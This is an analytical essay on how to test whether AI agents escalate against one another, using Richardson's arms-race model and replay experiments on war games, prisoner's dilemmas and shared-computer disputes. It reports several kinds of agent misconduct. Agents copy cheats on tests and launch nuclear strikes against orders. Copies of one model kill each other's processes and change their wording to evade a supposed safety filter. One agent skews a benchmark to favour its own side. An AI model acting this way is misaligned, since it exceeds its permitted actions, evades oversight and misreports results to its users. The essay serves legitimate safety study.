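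The researchers then tested 12 other people individually. The motor pressed on each volunteer's finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the volunteer tried to reproduce it. Volunteers consistently used too much force when they pressed directly on their own finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the effects of a person's own movements and weakens the resulting sensation by about half. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* describes the same pattern in later work and models how it arises.

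Testing only pairs would have shown that the force rose, but not why. Testing people against the motor ruled out the other person's behaviour and traced the rise to how each person perceived force. In Richardson's terms, neither side needed a grievance or a wish to get ahead, because each one's attempt to respond equally was in fact a reaction of about 1.38. Aiming only to keep up with a rival, as agents are advised to do, is therefore safe only if the agent judges both sides' actions by the same standard. Testers could check this by asking a model to rate the severity of the same action, described sometimes as its own and sometimes as its rival's.

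Anthropic used scripted peers to test how easily its models could be deceived. In one test, an agent chose a route using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. The scouts were not rivals, but the same design with a scripted rival would measure how much an agent escalates at each level of the rival's aggressiveness.

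An unrealistic script can give misleading results. In Vaid's study of cheating among coding agents, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. A rival whose moves were invented by testers might also provoke a weaker reaction than a real one. Drawing the moves at random from the logs of real agents would avoid this.

### Randomised exposure

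With enough agents, testers can randomly choose which ones see an escalation. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in every other respect, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so this works even when testers can't save and restore the whole system.

Vaid used this design and varied the number of accepted cheats in a team's shared record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

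| Model | No cheats shown | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat produced most of the effect. If agents react to a rival's escalation in the same way, using one coefficient for all hostile acts would understate the response to the first act and overstate the response to later ones.

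Vaid also found a common cause that looked like an effect of teamwork. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anything from one another in the shared record. The difference came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

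Even when a randomised experiment finds a difference, the other agent may have little to do with it. When Vaid presented a cheat as a teammate's, all 84 agents copied it, but 72 of 84 also copied it when the record described it as their own earlier attempt, so most of the effect did not depend on a teammate. In a study of arms races, testers should likewise vary who made the hostile move.

### Predicting the whole system

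Reaction coefficients measured on agents individually should predict what happens when the agents interact. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this idea in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using social networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers first asked single agents to make this decision, 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number sharing. These measurements accurately predicted how far posts spread through the full networks, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the agents.

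The prediction failed when Baumann and Starnini used only the fraction of accounts that had shared the post. An agent almost never shared it when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The agents were therefore not responding to just the number of contacts sharing or just the fraction. If agents in an arms race respond similarly, a coefficient measured with one rival may not apply to each rival when there are ten. Baumann and Starnini's agents also had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, which made them easier to predict than agents with a long shared history.

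In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of interactions from group behaviour. They ran about 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents, that discussed a two-sided question for eight rounds. Each agent received messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts in separate inboxes. The fitted model predicts an agent's next opinion from its own leaning and a pull from each contact. The leaning corresponds to Richardson's grievance term, and the pull corresponds to his reaction term.

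The researchers fitted the model on some questions and tested it on others. It predicted the next opinion with 75–86% accuracy, on a measure where always predicting no change scores 50%. A version that left out the influence of other agents scored 45–61%. This comparison follows the logic of a Granger test but uses new questions, so it also guards against overfitting. For GPT-4o-mini, the model also worked on types of network it had not been fitted to.

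The strength of the pull depended on the relationship. When El and colleagues used the same strength for friendly and unfriendly contacts, accuracy fell almost to chance for some models. Friendly contacts pulled strongly, while unfriendly ones usually pulled weakly in the same direction instead of pushing the agent away. GPT-4o-mini, however, did move away from unfriendly contacts on political statements. A label such as "rival" in the instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave like one.

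The study measured persuasion, not escalation. Its coefficients come from observed behaviour, and El and colleagues leave experiments that alter the messages or connections to future work. They also found that rerunning the same community with only the models' random choices changed often led to a different outcome. The fitted model could predict how often each kind of outcome occurred, but could not reliably predict which one a given community would reach. A forecast for an arms race should probably also be a probability, such as a 20% chance of an attack within 40 turns.

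### How many runs

In the invented example, suppose A's answers to identical input have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 50 replays of each version of B's move, the testers would estimate k at 0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Even if they knew all the other coefficients exactly, the growth factor could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.05, so they could not tell whether the race runs away. To have an 80% chance of ruling out k = 0.5, the boundary for a runaway race, they would need about 390 replays of each version. Raising B's move by 8 points instead of 4 would reduce this to about 100, if A's response is linear.

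Published studies differ considerably in sample size. *ReplayRCA* uses five runs for each action and five for its placebo, so each success rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Five runs are enough to find an obvious mistake but not to measure a moderate reaction. Vaid chose the number of agents by simulating the experiment with rates from earlier experiments, and usually settled on 84 per condition.

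Many replays from one saved game show only how an agent acts in one situation. Li and colleagues therefore treated the 30 games, not the 4,335 replays, as independent when calculating margins of error. For the same effort, ten replays from each of 40 games are usually a better guide to an agent's behavior than 400 replays from a single game.

Short logs also bias a regression. In a log of ten moves, a true carry-over of 0.5 is estimated at about 0.25 on average, so fatigue looks stronger than it is and a runaway race can look safe. Averaging the estimates from a hundred such logs does not remove the bias. Replays avoid it because the testers set the earlier moves themselves.

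### Agents that change or anticipate

An agent's reaction coefficient may change during a game. Testers can check by replaying moves from the early, middle and late stages of a single run. They should lower the rival's move as well as raise it, because an agent that matches every increase but ignores reductions could ratchet upwards even if its average reaction looks moderate.

Reaction is harder to detect in an agent that anticipates its rival. The agent may escalate because it expects an attack, whatever the rival did last. A replay test would then give a reaction coefficient near zero, even though the agent would not have escalated if it had known its rival was harmless. To detect this, testers have to change the agent's expectations while keeping the history fixed.

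*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* describes an experiment that comes close. The researchers reset the pricing runs to earlier points, erased the agent's notes and replaced its written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally, by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers erased the notes and left the price history unchanged in both cases, so the difference between the results came from the agent's plans.

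Instructions can also encourage agents to anticipate each other. In Riedl's guessing game, agents with ordinary instructions showed little coordinated alignment. When Riedl gave them different personas and told them to "think about what other agents might do", their guesses began to complement one another. The agents still could not see each other's guesses, so they could not have been reacting to them.

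To study an arms race, testers could vary whether the rival's last move was mild or harsh, and whether they tell the agent that its rival is a fixed script that will never attack or is free to choose. If the agent's behaviour changes only with the last move, it is reacting, and if it changes only with the description of the rival, it is anticipating. When the rival is a copy of the same model, an agent may predict the rival's behaviour by working out what it would do itself. Testers could measure how much of the agents' escalation depends on that prediction by telling some that they face a copy and others that they face a different model.

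## Applying the tests to crisis games and negotiation

Most claims that language-model agents push each other to escalate come from crisis games, in which models run rival countries and researchers record their actions. The models escalate often in these games, but it is much less clear how much of that escalation is a reaction to the other side, because researchers have rarely changed one side's move and checked how the other side's response changed.

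### Eight nations and a straight line

Rivera and colleagues ran a war game in which the same model played all eight nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran ten games for each combination of model and scenario, or 150 in all.

None of the safety-trained models' escalation scores looks like a runaway race. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 on the first turn of the neutral scenario to 26.02 on the last. This is an increase of 156%, not the 256% that Rivera and colleagues report. The score rose by about 1.7 points per turn up to turn 8 and by 0.6 after that. In Richardson's equations, a slowing rise suggests a race that will settle, but the margins of error of four to five points are too wide to be sure that the rise slowed. The other three safety-trained models had lower average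 scores on turn 14 than on turn 8, with GPT-4's falling from 10.80 to 5.75.

The "arms-race" label is based on military capacity, which rose for every model in every scenario. But an agent that armed once per turn regardless of what its rivals did would also gain capacity steadily, adding 14 units over the game.

The prompts also gave the agents what Richardson would call grievances. They listed fixed levels of "aggression" and "willingness to use force" for each nation, and described Orange as wanting to regain its historic borders by all available means.

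The agents' stated reasons are mixed evidence that they armed in response to other nations. After Orange invaded Purple, a GPT-4 agent running Green, a nation that largely avoids conflict, wrote that it had to secure its defences to avoid becoming a target, and then armed. A Claude 2.0 agent running Purple wrote that it wanted to calm a dispute over a cyberattack. It armed anyway, giving only the reason that this would enhance Purple's capabilities.

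The first turn provides better evidence because no agent has yet seen another agent's move. The neutral and invasion scenarios differ only in the opening account of Orange's attack on Purple, so any consistent difference between their first-turn scores is due to that account. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Neutral | Cyberattack | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
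| GPT-3.5 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Claude 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.3 |

The four safety-trained models scored 4 to 5.5 points higher after an invasion, a rise that chance would not easily explain. GPT-4-Base showed no such rise. So most of the models respond to aggression, but perhaps only by protesting. Publicly criticising another country scores 12 points, so if three of the eight nations did it, the average would rise by 4.5 points without any nation buying weapons.

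Rivera and colleagues hid the record of past actions in one of their prompt variations, and this made no significant difference to the scores. This result doesn't rule out that the agents were reacting to each other, because they could still learn who was arming from the daily summary of consequences and the changes in each nation's military capacity.

### What the released data could settle

Rivera and colleagues released their game records and code, so anyone can check whether the nations were racing. The outcome to predict is the number of arming actions a nation takes in a turn. There are 1,040 observations for each model and scenario, from eight nations in ten games over the 13 turns in which a nation has a previous turn to react to.

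A regression could predict a nation's arming on each turn from its own and its rivals' arming on the previous turn. It would need a separate constant for each nation, to account for fixed ambitions such as Orange's, and one for each turn, in case all agents arm more as the game goes on. If rivals' arming still predicted a nation's own, the reason could be news specific to that game, since every nation reads the same daily summary.

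The nations' different relationships can help distinguish an arms race from other causes of rising arms levels. Red does not accept Pink's independence, so Pink has much more reason than Green to worry when Red arms. If Pink usually arms more than Green on the turn after Red does, and Red responds to Pink in the same way, Red and Pink are in an arms race. If Pink and Green respond equally, they are more likely to be copying Red or reacting to the news. If neither responds, their rising arms levels reflect habit or instructions. Ten games may not be enough to distinguish these cases, because observations from the same game are not independent.

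A tester could run a more decisive experiment by using the released code to put one model-run nation among seven scripted ones that wait every turn. If the model-run nation's military capacity rose as fast as before, the other nations' arming would not be needed to explain the original result.

### Newer models and human players

Later studies have mostly confirmed that models escalate, but they haven't explained why. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that reports similar results for 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Disobeying an order is worrying whatever the cause, but it is not evidence of an arms race.

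Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Rivera and colleagues also point to earlier war games in which people tended to act more cautiously than the agents in their own study.

A player can be more aggressive without reacting more strongly to its rival. To compare how people and models react, researchers would have to show both groups the same crisis and vary only the rival's last move.

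### Nuclear crises between two models

Payne's simulated crises have only two sides, which makes them easier to analyse. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. A side won outright if the territory balance moved five points in its favour. The table shows the share of each model's games in which its actions reached a given value on Payne's escalation ladder.

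| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row is misleading about GPT-5.2. Its 14% comes from two games, and it didn't choose full nuclear war in either. It chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the game's accident rule raised both to 1,000. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, on turn 4 of a scenario in which its instructions warned of an imminent first strike.

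The second row probably overstates nuclear use a little because it counts every action with a value of 450 or more. That includes a threat to destroy the rival's cities, which has a value of 850 even though no weapon goes off. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

The models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, although eight of their 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

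A simpler explanation is that the game discouraged concessions. Territory went to whichever side took the more severe action, so conceding usually meant losing territory. Several scenarios also described backing down as the start of a collapse, with allies defecting and rivals everywhere taking advantage. A version of the game that rewarded mutual concessions would help show whether the models are unwilling to concede or were just playing to win.

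The strongest sign that agents adjusted to their opponents comes from three games in the same scenario, which tested alliance leadership. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, an attack on a military base in the rival's homeland, and the one between Claude and Gemini reached 850. But each pairing played only one game, and Claude and Gemini might have escalated that far against any opponent.

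### What a deadline does

Twelve of the games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had only the general limit of 40. GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 without a deadline, slightly below the value of a full-scale conventional assault, and 200 with one, above the value of moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight deadline games. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

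The deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, the rival was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it was plotting to overthrow the government, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time. He also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. That would be useful evidence, but he does not list that scenario among those used in the nine open-ended games.

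*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a cleaner test of deadlines, using a much simpler game. In each round, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game was limited to ten rounds. When the agents did not know about the limit, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew, every game did.

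Game theorists would expect this. In the tenth and last round, a calculating agent has no future peace to protect, so it attacks. If both sides know this, neither has a reason to keep the peace in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning continues back to the first.

A deadline can therefore cause an escalation that no earlier provocation explains. In one of Payne's 20-turn games, GPT-5.2 chose a conventional assault (80) on turn 18 and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) on turn 19. It wrote that it had to match a nuclear move it expected from Gemini, but Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay conventional. A reaction coefficient estimated from the first 18 turns would not have predicted this jump, so testers should also replay moves close to any deadline the agents know about.

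### Do threats provoke escalation?

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but his figures show only that they usually failed. He counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. In the other 208 cases it either escalated or stayed at the same level. Payne does not give separate figures for these two outcomes, so it is unclear how often threats made things worse.

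There is also no figure for how often rivals de-escalated on turns without a threat. If the rate was 15%, threats may have helped, and if it was 40%, they may have backfired. Even that comparison would be imperfect because agents are more likely to make threats when a crisis is getting worse. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the result mostly describes how other agents treated one unconvincing opponent.

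The figures for nuclear actions have the same weakness. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at or above nuclear signalling. For actions with a value of 450 or more, Payne reports 18% in his main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix.

His accident rule could answer this much better. Each nuclear-level action had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of becoming more severe by accident. If rivals respond more harshly after an accident than when the same choice is carried out as intended, they are reacting.

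The comparison must group turns with the same chance of an accident, because that chance depended on how much risk of miscalculation the agent saw. There were only 46 accidents, 34 of them on one side, so the estimate would be rough. But the agents never told their rivals that an escalation had been accidental, and Payne found that rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate. Rivals should therefore respond to accidents much as they do to deliberate moves.

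Payne's published results also include each agent's forecast of its rival's next action. An analyst could check whether an agent's move responds to the rival's last action or to the one it expects next. These will often be similar, so the most informative turns are those where an agent expects its rival to act differently than it just did.

### Attacks before any provocation

Anticipation explains Chupilkin's results better than reaction does. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of each version, for a total of 320.

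| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% | 0.02 |
| Two agents, length known | 100% | 1.7 |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents with public messages, length unknown | 42.5% | 0.03 |

In the basic version, almost every attack came in the first round, before the rival had done anything. Many agents said they struck first as a precaution. In Richardson's equations, an attack like this would count towards the grievance term. Because the first attack ends the game, nobody can retaliate, so the experiment cannot measure a spiral.

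Public messages seem to have reduced attacks from 65% to 42.5%. Most of this drop must have happened before the agents could read any messages, because each message became visible only in the following round and nearly all the attacks still came in the first. Perhaps being able to talk later made the agents more likely to wait.

Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in an attack to 81.3%. Chupilkin considers this consistent with the theory that a world with several powers is less stable than one with two. Much of the rise may simply come from having more agents that could attack. If each agent independently had a 41% chance of attacking, 65% of two-agent games and 79% of three-agent games would contain an attack, even though no agent had become more aggressive. The models differed a good deal in aggressiveness, which makes the expected rise smaller, so the third agent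 may have had some further effect. To measure that effect, testers should compare attack rates per agent rather than per game.

### Retaliation in repeated games

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, play continues after a defection, so agents can retaliate. A simple measure of reaction is the chance that an agent defects after its rival defected, minus the chance that it defects after its rival cooperated. The table shows this difference for some standard strategies.

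| Strategy | Chance of defecting after rival cooperates | Chance of defecting after rival defects | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (copy the rival's last move) | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgive 10% of defections) | 0% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, after cooperating itself | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, after defecting itself | 100% | 0% | −1 |

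An agent that always defects is as hostile as possible but does not react to its rival. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and switches otherwise. Its reaction changes sign depending on its own last move, so a single average over all rounds could be near zero even though it responds to every move its rival makes. Testers should therefore calculate the measure separately for rounds after the agent cooperated and rounds after it defected.

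Reacting strongly is dangerous when agents make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate (C) until A defects (D) by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| B | C | C | C | D | C | D |

B punishes A in round 4, A punishes B in round 5, and the feud continues until someone makes another mistake. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player in the feud alternates between 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 per round.

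A second mistake can either end the feud or make it worse. In each round of the feud, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the one due to defect cooperates by mistake, both players go back to cooperating. If the one due to cooperate defects, both go on defecting until there is another mistake.

The long-run average follows from how often these changes happen. Let e be the small chance that any given move goes wrong. Peace ends with probability 2e per round, because either player can start a feud. A feud turns into peace with probability e and into mutual defection with probability e. Mutual defection turns back into a feud with probability 2e. In the long run, the players must leave peace as often as they return to it, so they spend twice as much time feuding as at peace. By the same reasoning, they spend twice as much time feuding as in mutual defection. The shares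 are a quarter peace, half feud and a quarter mutual defection, and the average payoff is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who tossed a coin for every move would also average 2.25. The long-run average does not depend on the error rate, so even very rare mistakes eventually cut it from 3 to 2.25, though they take longer to do so. If one move in 1,000 goes wrong, the first feud starts after about 500 rounds.

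Generous tit-for-tat limits the damage from a mistaken defection. With a reaction of 0.9, each defection provokes another nine times out of ten, so a single mistake leads to ten defections on average, including the first. For a strategy that responds only to the rival's last move, the reaction works like the branching ratio of a Hawkes process. It can't go above 1, so the feud can continue indefinitely but can't grow.

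### How language models retaliate

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of this game and collected almost 32,000 decisions by language models, each with a written reason. The models played against one another and against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases, and the more successful strategies in one phase received more places in the next. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after any round, and the agents knew this probability.

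In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt them badly in hostile environments. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and often tried to restore cooperation after a rival had exploited it. These were small models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran each combination of conditions only once, so the differences may not hold for other models or even in another tournament.

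We cannot tell from the descriptions which model reacts most to its opponent, because a ruthless model may defect often whatever its opponent does. To compare the models, we would need each one's defection rates after its opponent cooperates and after its opponent defects.

The models' stated reasons also combined reaction to the opponent with other considerations. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini's output cited the opponent's record of two defections and one cooperation. Its stated reasons for defecting were that the game might end soon and that the opponent seemed likely to defect again. Gemini used the past defections to predict the opponent's behavior, which is closer to anticipation than to revenge.

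The tournaments already allow a causal test, because one of the standard strategies chooses at random, which rules out a common cause. If a model defects more often after the random player defects than after it cooperates, by more than chance would explain, the model is reacting to those moves. In the first phase of a tournament with a 10% chance of ending, each model would make about 35 usable decisions. That is enough to recognise something like tit-for-tat, but the margin of error for a moderate reaction would be as large as 0.3. Running a few hundred more matches against the random player would reduce that margin and take little compute.

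### Bargaining and bidding

Bargaining is harder to interpret because a tough demand may make the other side give way. Suppose a seller asks for 60% of the gains from a deal instead of 50%, and the buyer lowers its own demand from 50% to 45%. The buyer's reaction coefficient is −0.5. There is no race, but the seller has learned that a higher demand works, and it may ask for even more next time. A replay test should therefore measure both the buyer's response to the seller's demand and the seller's next demand after a buyer's reply set by the tester.

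*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) studied bargaining under pressure in a game about American attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight models played as the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility, and this framing halved the chance of a peaceful settlement. Greenland passed peacefully to the United States in 1.9% of games, and only with three of the eight models.

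The framing may have acted as a common cause by making every player more suspicious before the first move. To isolate reaction, researchers could keep the framing fixed and have a script play the United States, making a threat in half the games and an offer in the other half.

Adl and Williams used inverse game theory to try to infer the motives behind the models' choices. This method assumes that a player chooses actions according to a weighted sum of several goals, then finds the weights that best explain the player's actions. Of their five weights, the closest to a reaction coefficient is the one for reciprocity, meaning a preference for answering kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. But because the weights are inferred from actions in the games, suspicion shared by the players could be mistaken for reciprocity if the method doesn't account for it. A tester could check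 the weights by changing a rival's last move and seeing whether they correctly predict the model's response.

The dollar auction, a game devised by the economist Martin Shubik, is a simple example of escalation. Two players bid for a dollar, and the higher bidder wins it, but both pay what they bid. A player who has bid 90 cents against a rival's 95 will lose 90 cents by stopping, so bidding a dollar to break even looks attractive. The rival then stands to lose 95 cents and has a reason to bid $1.05. Bidding can continue far beyond a dollar.

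The rules of this game require each bid to be higher than the last, so rising bids are not evidence of a strong reaction. A better measure is the probability that an agent bids again after its rival outbids it. If that probability is 0.5 for both players, an opening bid leads to one more bid on average. If it is 0.9, an opening bid leads to nine more.

A high probability of bidding again could come from rivalry or from reluctance to write off money already committed. To separate the two, testers could replay the same decision, with the same amount at stake and the same price, but replace the rival with a machine that raises the price on a fixed schedule. If the agent bids again just as often, rivalry has little effect on its decision.

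## Applying the tests to shared computer systems and cyber defence

The crisis games were designed to give every agent a rival. On a shared computer, agents can become rivals by accident, because one agent's ordinary work can undo another's. In cyber defence, attackers and defenders are already opponents, but they do different jobs with different tools, which makes a race harder to recognise.

### A turf war nobody planned

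Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report on pre-release tests, describes a fight between copies of Mythos 5 during internal use. The agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes started several in the same directory, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on requests. Many killed the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own with disguises and decoys. Nobody had given them conflicting orders, so the shared workspace probably caused the fight.

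Some of the agents wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and killing processes over certain keywords, so they changed their vocabulary. They were reacting to a rival without knowing they had one. A search of their reasoning for mentions of rivals would have missed this reaction, but a rerun in which nobody killed their processes would have revealed it.

Anthropic's monitoring found only this one turf war, and the whole group of related problems, such as getting around restrictions, appeared in less than 0.01% of the outputs checked. This suggests that such fights are rare, but it doesn't show how likely agents are to fight when they meet, since most presumably had a workspace to themselves. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to count how often agents accidentally shared a workspace without fighting.

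### Three agents and one program

Two months later, Anthropic published its experiment with three agents and one Python program. It said behaviour in real-world deployment had inspired the experiment. It did not name the incident, but the fight over the maths problems is a close match. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth. Each model competed against copies of itself in 120 four-hour runs.

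Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and responded with increasingly aggressive sabotage. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Outcome | What it required | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Force | An agent locked the others out | Whether the losers would have escalated further if they could |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part | How hard they fought before giving up |
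| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution | Whether force came first |
| Not settled | None of these within four hours | Whether the fight was still getting worse |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With 120 runs per model, the difference is too large to be due to chance. But all the runs used the same basic situation, so they are much weaker evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave in a different dispute. In the fight over the maths problems, Mythos 5 killed its rivals' processes, and the system card mentions no truce. One possible reason is that agents cannot negotiate with a rival they have mistaken for a safety filter.

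Anthropic suspects that the older models did worse because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. Training may also have played a part. A commentator who shared the study on the forum LessWrong could not tell whether the truces had emerged on their own or Anthropic had trained its models to cooperate. Anderson worries that training could instead make agents less cooperative. Making them harder to exploit may also tie them more tightly to their current goal, and overeager agents could turn small mistakes in their instructions into serious conflicts.

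The truce rate also comes from runs in which copies of the same model negotiate with each other. If one Mythos 5 agent proposes a truce, the other two are likely to accept because they reason in much the same way. A truce needs everyone's agreement, so a single Opus 4.6 agent could prevent one by refusing. Runs with mixed models would show whether Mythos 5 can persuade a rival that is inclined to fight to accept a truce.

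### How strong is the evidence of a race?

There is good evidence that the agents were reacting to one another. They took countermeasures against each other, and some stopped escalating when they came to see the others' behaviour as the result of conflicting orders.

The experiment does not show how much of the escalation came from reaction. Each agent had to replace the same program to finish its job, so some interference would have happened regardless of how the others behaved. This corresponds to the grievance term in Richardson's equations. The agents might also have become more aggressive because they had been failing for hours. Anthropic did not report reaction or fatigue coefficients, or how severity changed from one move to the next, so we have no growth factor for judging whether the fights would have escalated without limit.

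A replay test could supply these numbers. Testers would save all four machines and the agents' histories at a moment when one agent, say the Rust agent, has just found its program gone. They would then run its next move many times in each of four versions:

- The TypeScript agent replaced the program once.
- The TypeScript agent set up a script that keeps removing it.
- The TypeScript agent set up the same script but left a note explaining its own orders.
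- A routine restart of the server removed the program, and no agent was involved.

The difference between the first two versions measures how the Rust agent reacts to a harsher move. If the note makes the agent much milder, its reaction depended on assuming hostile intent. If the agent responds as harshly to the restart as to the single replacement, it is probably being persistent rather than fighting back.

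Three agents can run away with coefficients at which two would settle, so testers should also repeat the experiment with two.

A test that changes only the rival's last move would miss some of the agents' reasons for escalating. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two agents' access. In its reasoning, it called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. An agent that thinks this way may escalate because of where it expects the fight to lead. Testers could tell some agents that a human will settle the dispute in ten minutes and see whether they wait.

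### Quick settlements and harsh fights

A fight that ends sooner can still be more severe. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, and the agents later reversed this and agreed a truce. In one hypothetical run, the agents replace each other's programs 30 times in four hours but never do anything worse. In another, an agent locks out both rivals after ten minutes, then restores their access and agrees a truce within the hour. Under Anthropic's categories, the first run would count as "not settled" and the second as "truce", although only the second involved a lockout.

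Differences in run time also complicate the comparison. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were unresolved after four. But Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, so a two-hour fight between them could contain more hostile acts than a four-hour fight between weaker ones. Testers should therefore report the harshest action in each run, the total severity, the number of moves before settlement and any damage the agents could not undo.

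Agents can keep competing in other ways after a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. This outcome is far better than sabotage, but a user whose agent lost might not consider it a success.

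### Attackers and defenders

In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use AI agents for both cyberattack and cyber defence. The attacking agents learn that more complex and aggressive attacks get them further into a network. The defending agents learn that active defence, which generally means disrupting the attacker's systems, works better than passive defence. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, both sides could end up launching attacks with real-world consequences. The essay gives no measurements to support this scenario.

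The risk of a runaway depends largely on whether the defender switches to active defence. A defender that only strengthens its network gives the attacker nothing to retaliate against, and the attacker may look for an easier target. The attacker's reaction coefficient, k, would then be negative, because more defence leads to less attack. The defender's coefficient, l, is positive, because it defends more when attacks increase. Their product, kl, is therefore negative and can't exceed ab. As long as both sides have some fatigue, the levels settle in Richardson's original equations, perhaps after some swings. If the defender hits back and the attacker responds in kind, both coefficients are positive and a runaway becomes possible.

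Testers therefore need the sign of the attacker's reaction before its size. Theory does not settle the sign.

### The arms-race ratio

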